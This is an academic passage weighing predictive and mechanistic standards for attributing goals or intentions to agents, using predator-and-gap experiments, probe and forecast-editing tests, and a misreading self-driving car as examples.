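The evidence needed to attribute intent depends on the standard used. Under a predictive standard, an observer may attribute an intention to an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) traces one formal version of this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under a mechanistic standard, the agent must also have an internal representation of the intended outcome that helps cause its actions.

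The predictive standard can be demanding if the researcher chooses the tests well. Suppose one hypothesis is that a predator is trying to block the gap in the fence, and another is that it stands in a certain place out of habit. In the familiar arena, both predict that it will stand at the gap 90% of the time, so watching it there can't favour either. If the researcher moves the gap, the first hypothesis still predicts 90%, while the second predicts, say, 20%. If the predator then stands at the new gap in eight of ten trials, the results favour the first hypothesis by about 2,600 to 1.

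This comparison covers only those two hypotheses. A rule such as "stand between the prey and the nearest opening" would predict the same results as an intention to block, so the behaviour-rule objection applies here too. Supporters of the predictive standard can reply that if the rule and the intention predict the same behaviour in every situation, the difference doesn't matter in practice.

The predictive standard also has a practical advantage, because outsiders often can't inspect an agent's network. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, estimate intentions from observed states and actions alone. They accept that such attributions may not be formally correct, but argue that people constantly explain behaviour this way because it is useful. They also warn that informal attributions risk self-deception, and propose measuring how reliable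 and interpretable the explanations are.

Behaviour alone can leave an agent's goal unclear. In an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random fits the goal as well as searching does. They also ask how an observer could distinguish wanting a particular piece of cheese from wanting any cheese, or wanting to stop being hungry. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments.

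The mechanistic standard avoids some of these problems, but the researcher still has to decide what a representation stands for. Activations that change when the prey is cornered might represent the corner, the distance to the prey or an approaching reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes analysing the syntax and semantics of goal representations separately. In the usual sense of these terms, identifying a representation's form would not establish what it means. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that probes also depend on the researcher's choice of goals, and conclude that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively.

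That conclusion seems too strong for a narrow question such as whether a predator intends to close a particular gap. Ward and colleagues' guarantee suggests a causal test that could be applied inside the network. A researcher would edit the predator's forecast so that the prey stays in the corner whether or not the predator guards the gap. If the predator was guarding the gap to keep the prey there, it should leave. The two standards would support different conclusions from the same findings:

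| Finding | Predictive standard | Mechanistic standard |
|---|---|---|
| The predator's value rises when the prey is cornered | Undecided | Undecided |
| It guards the gap wherever the gap is, and stops once the gap is shut | Intends to block | Undecided |
| A probe also decodes where the prey will run | Intends to block | Undecided |
| Editing the forecast as described also makes it leave the gap | Intends to block | Intends to block |
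| It keeps guarding the old position after the gap moves | Probably a habit | May intend to block, with a false belief about the gap |

The edit would need the usual controls. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent comes closest to the mechanistic standard, but its plans involved no other agent.

Both standards can be useful for the same system. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera misreads speed limits of 30 km/h as 80 km/h, so the car speeds up in slow zones. Cano Córdoba calls this "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding, and that description is good enough for protecting other road users. But someone repairing the car needs to know that it is trying to obey the limit, because the fault is in how it reads the signs.
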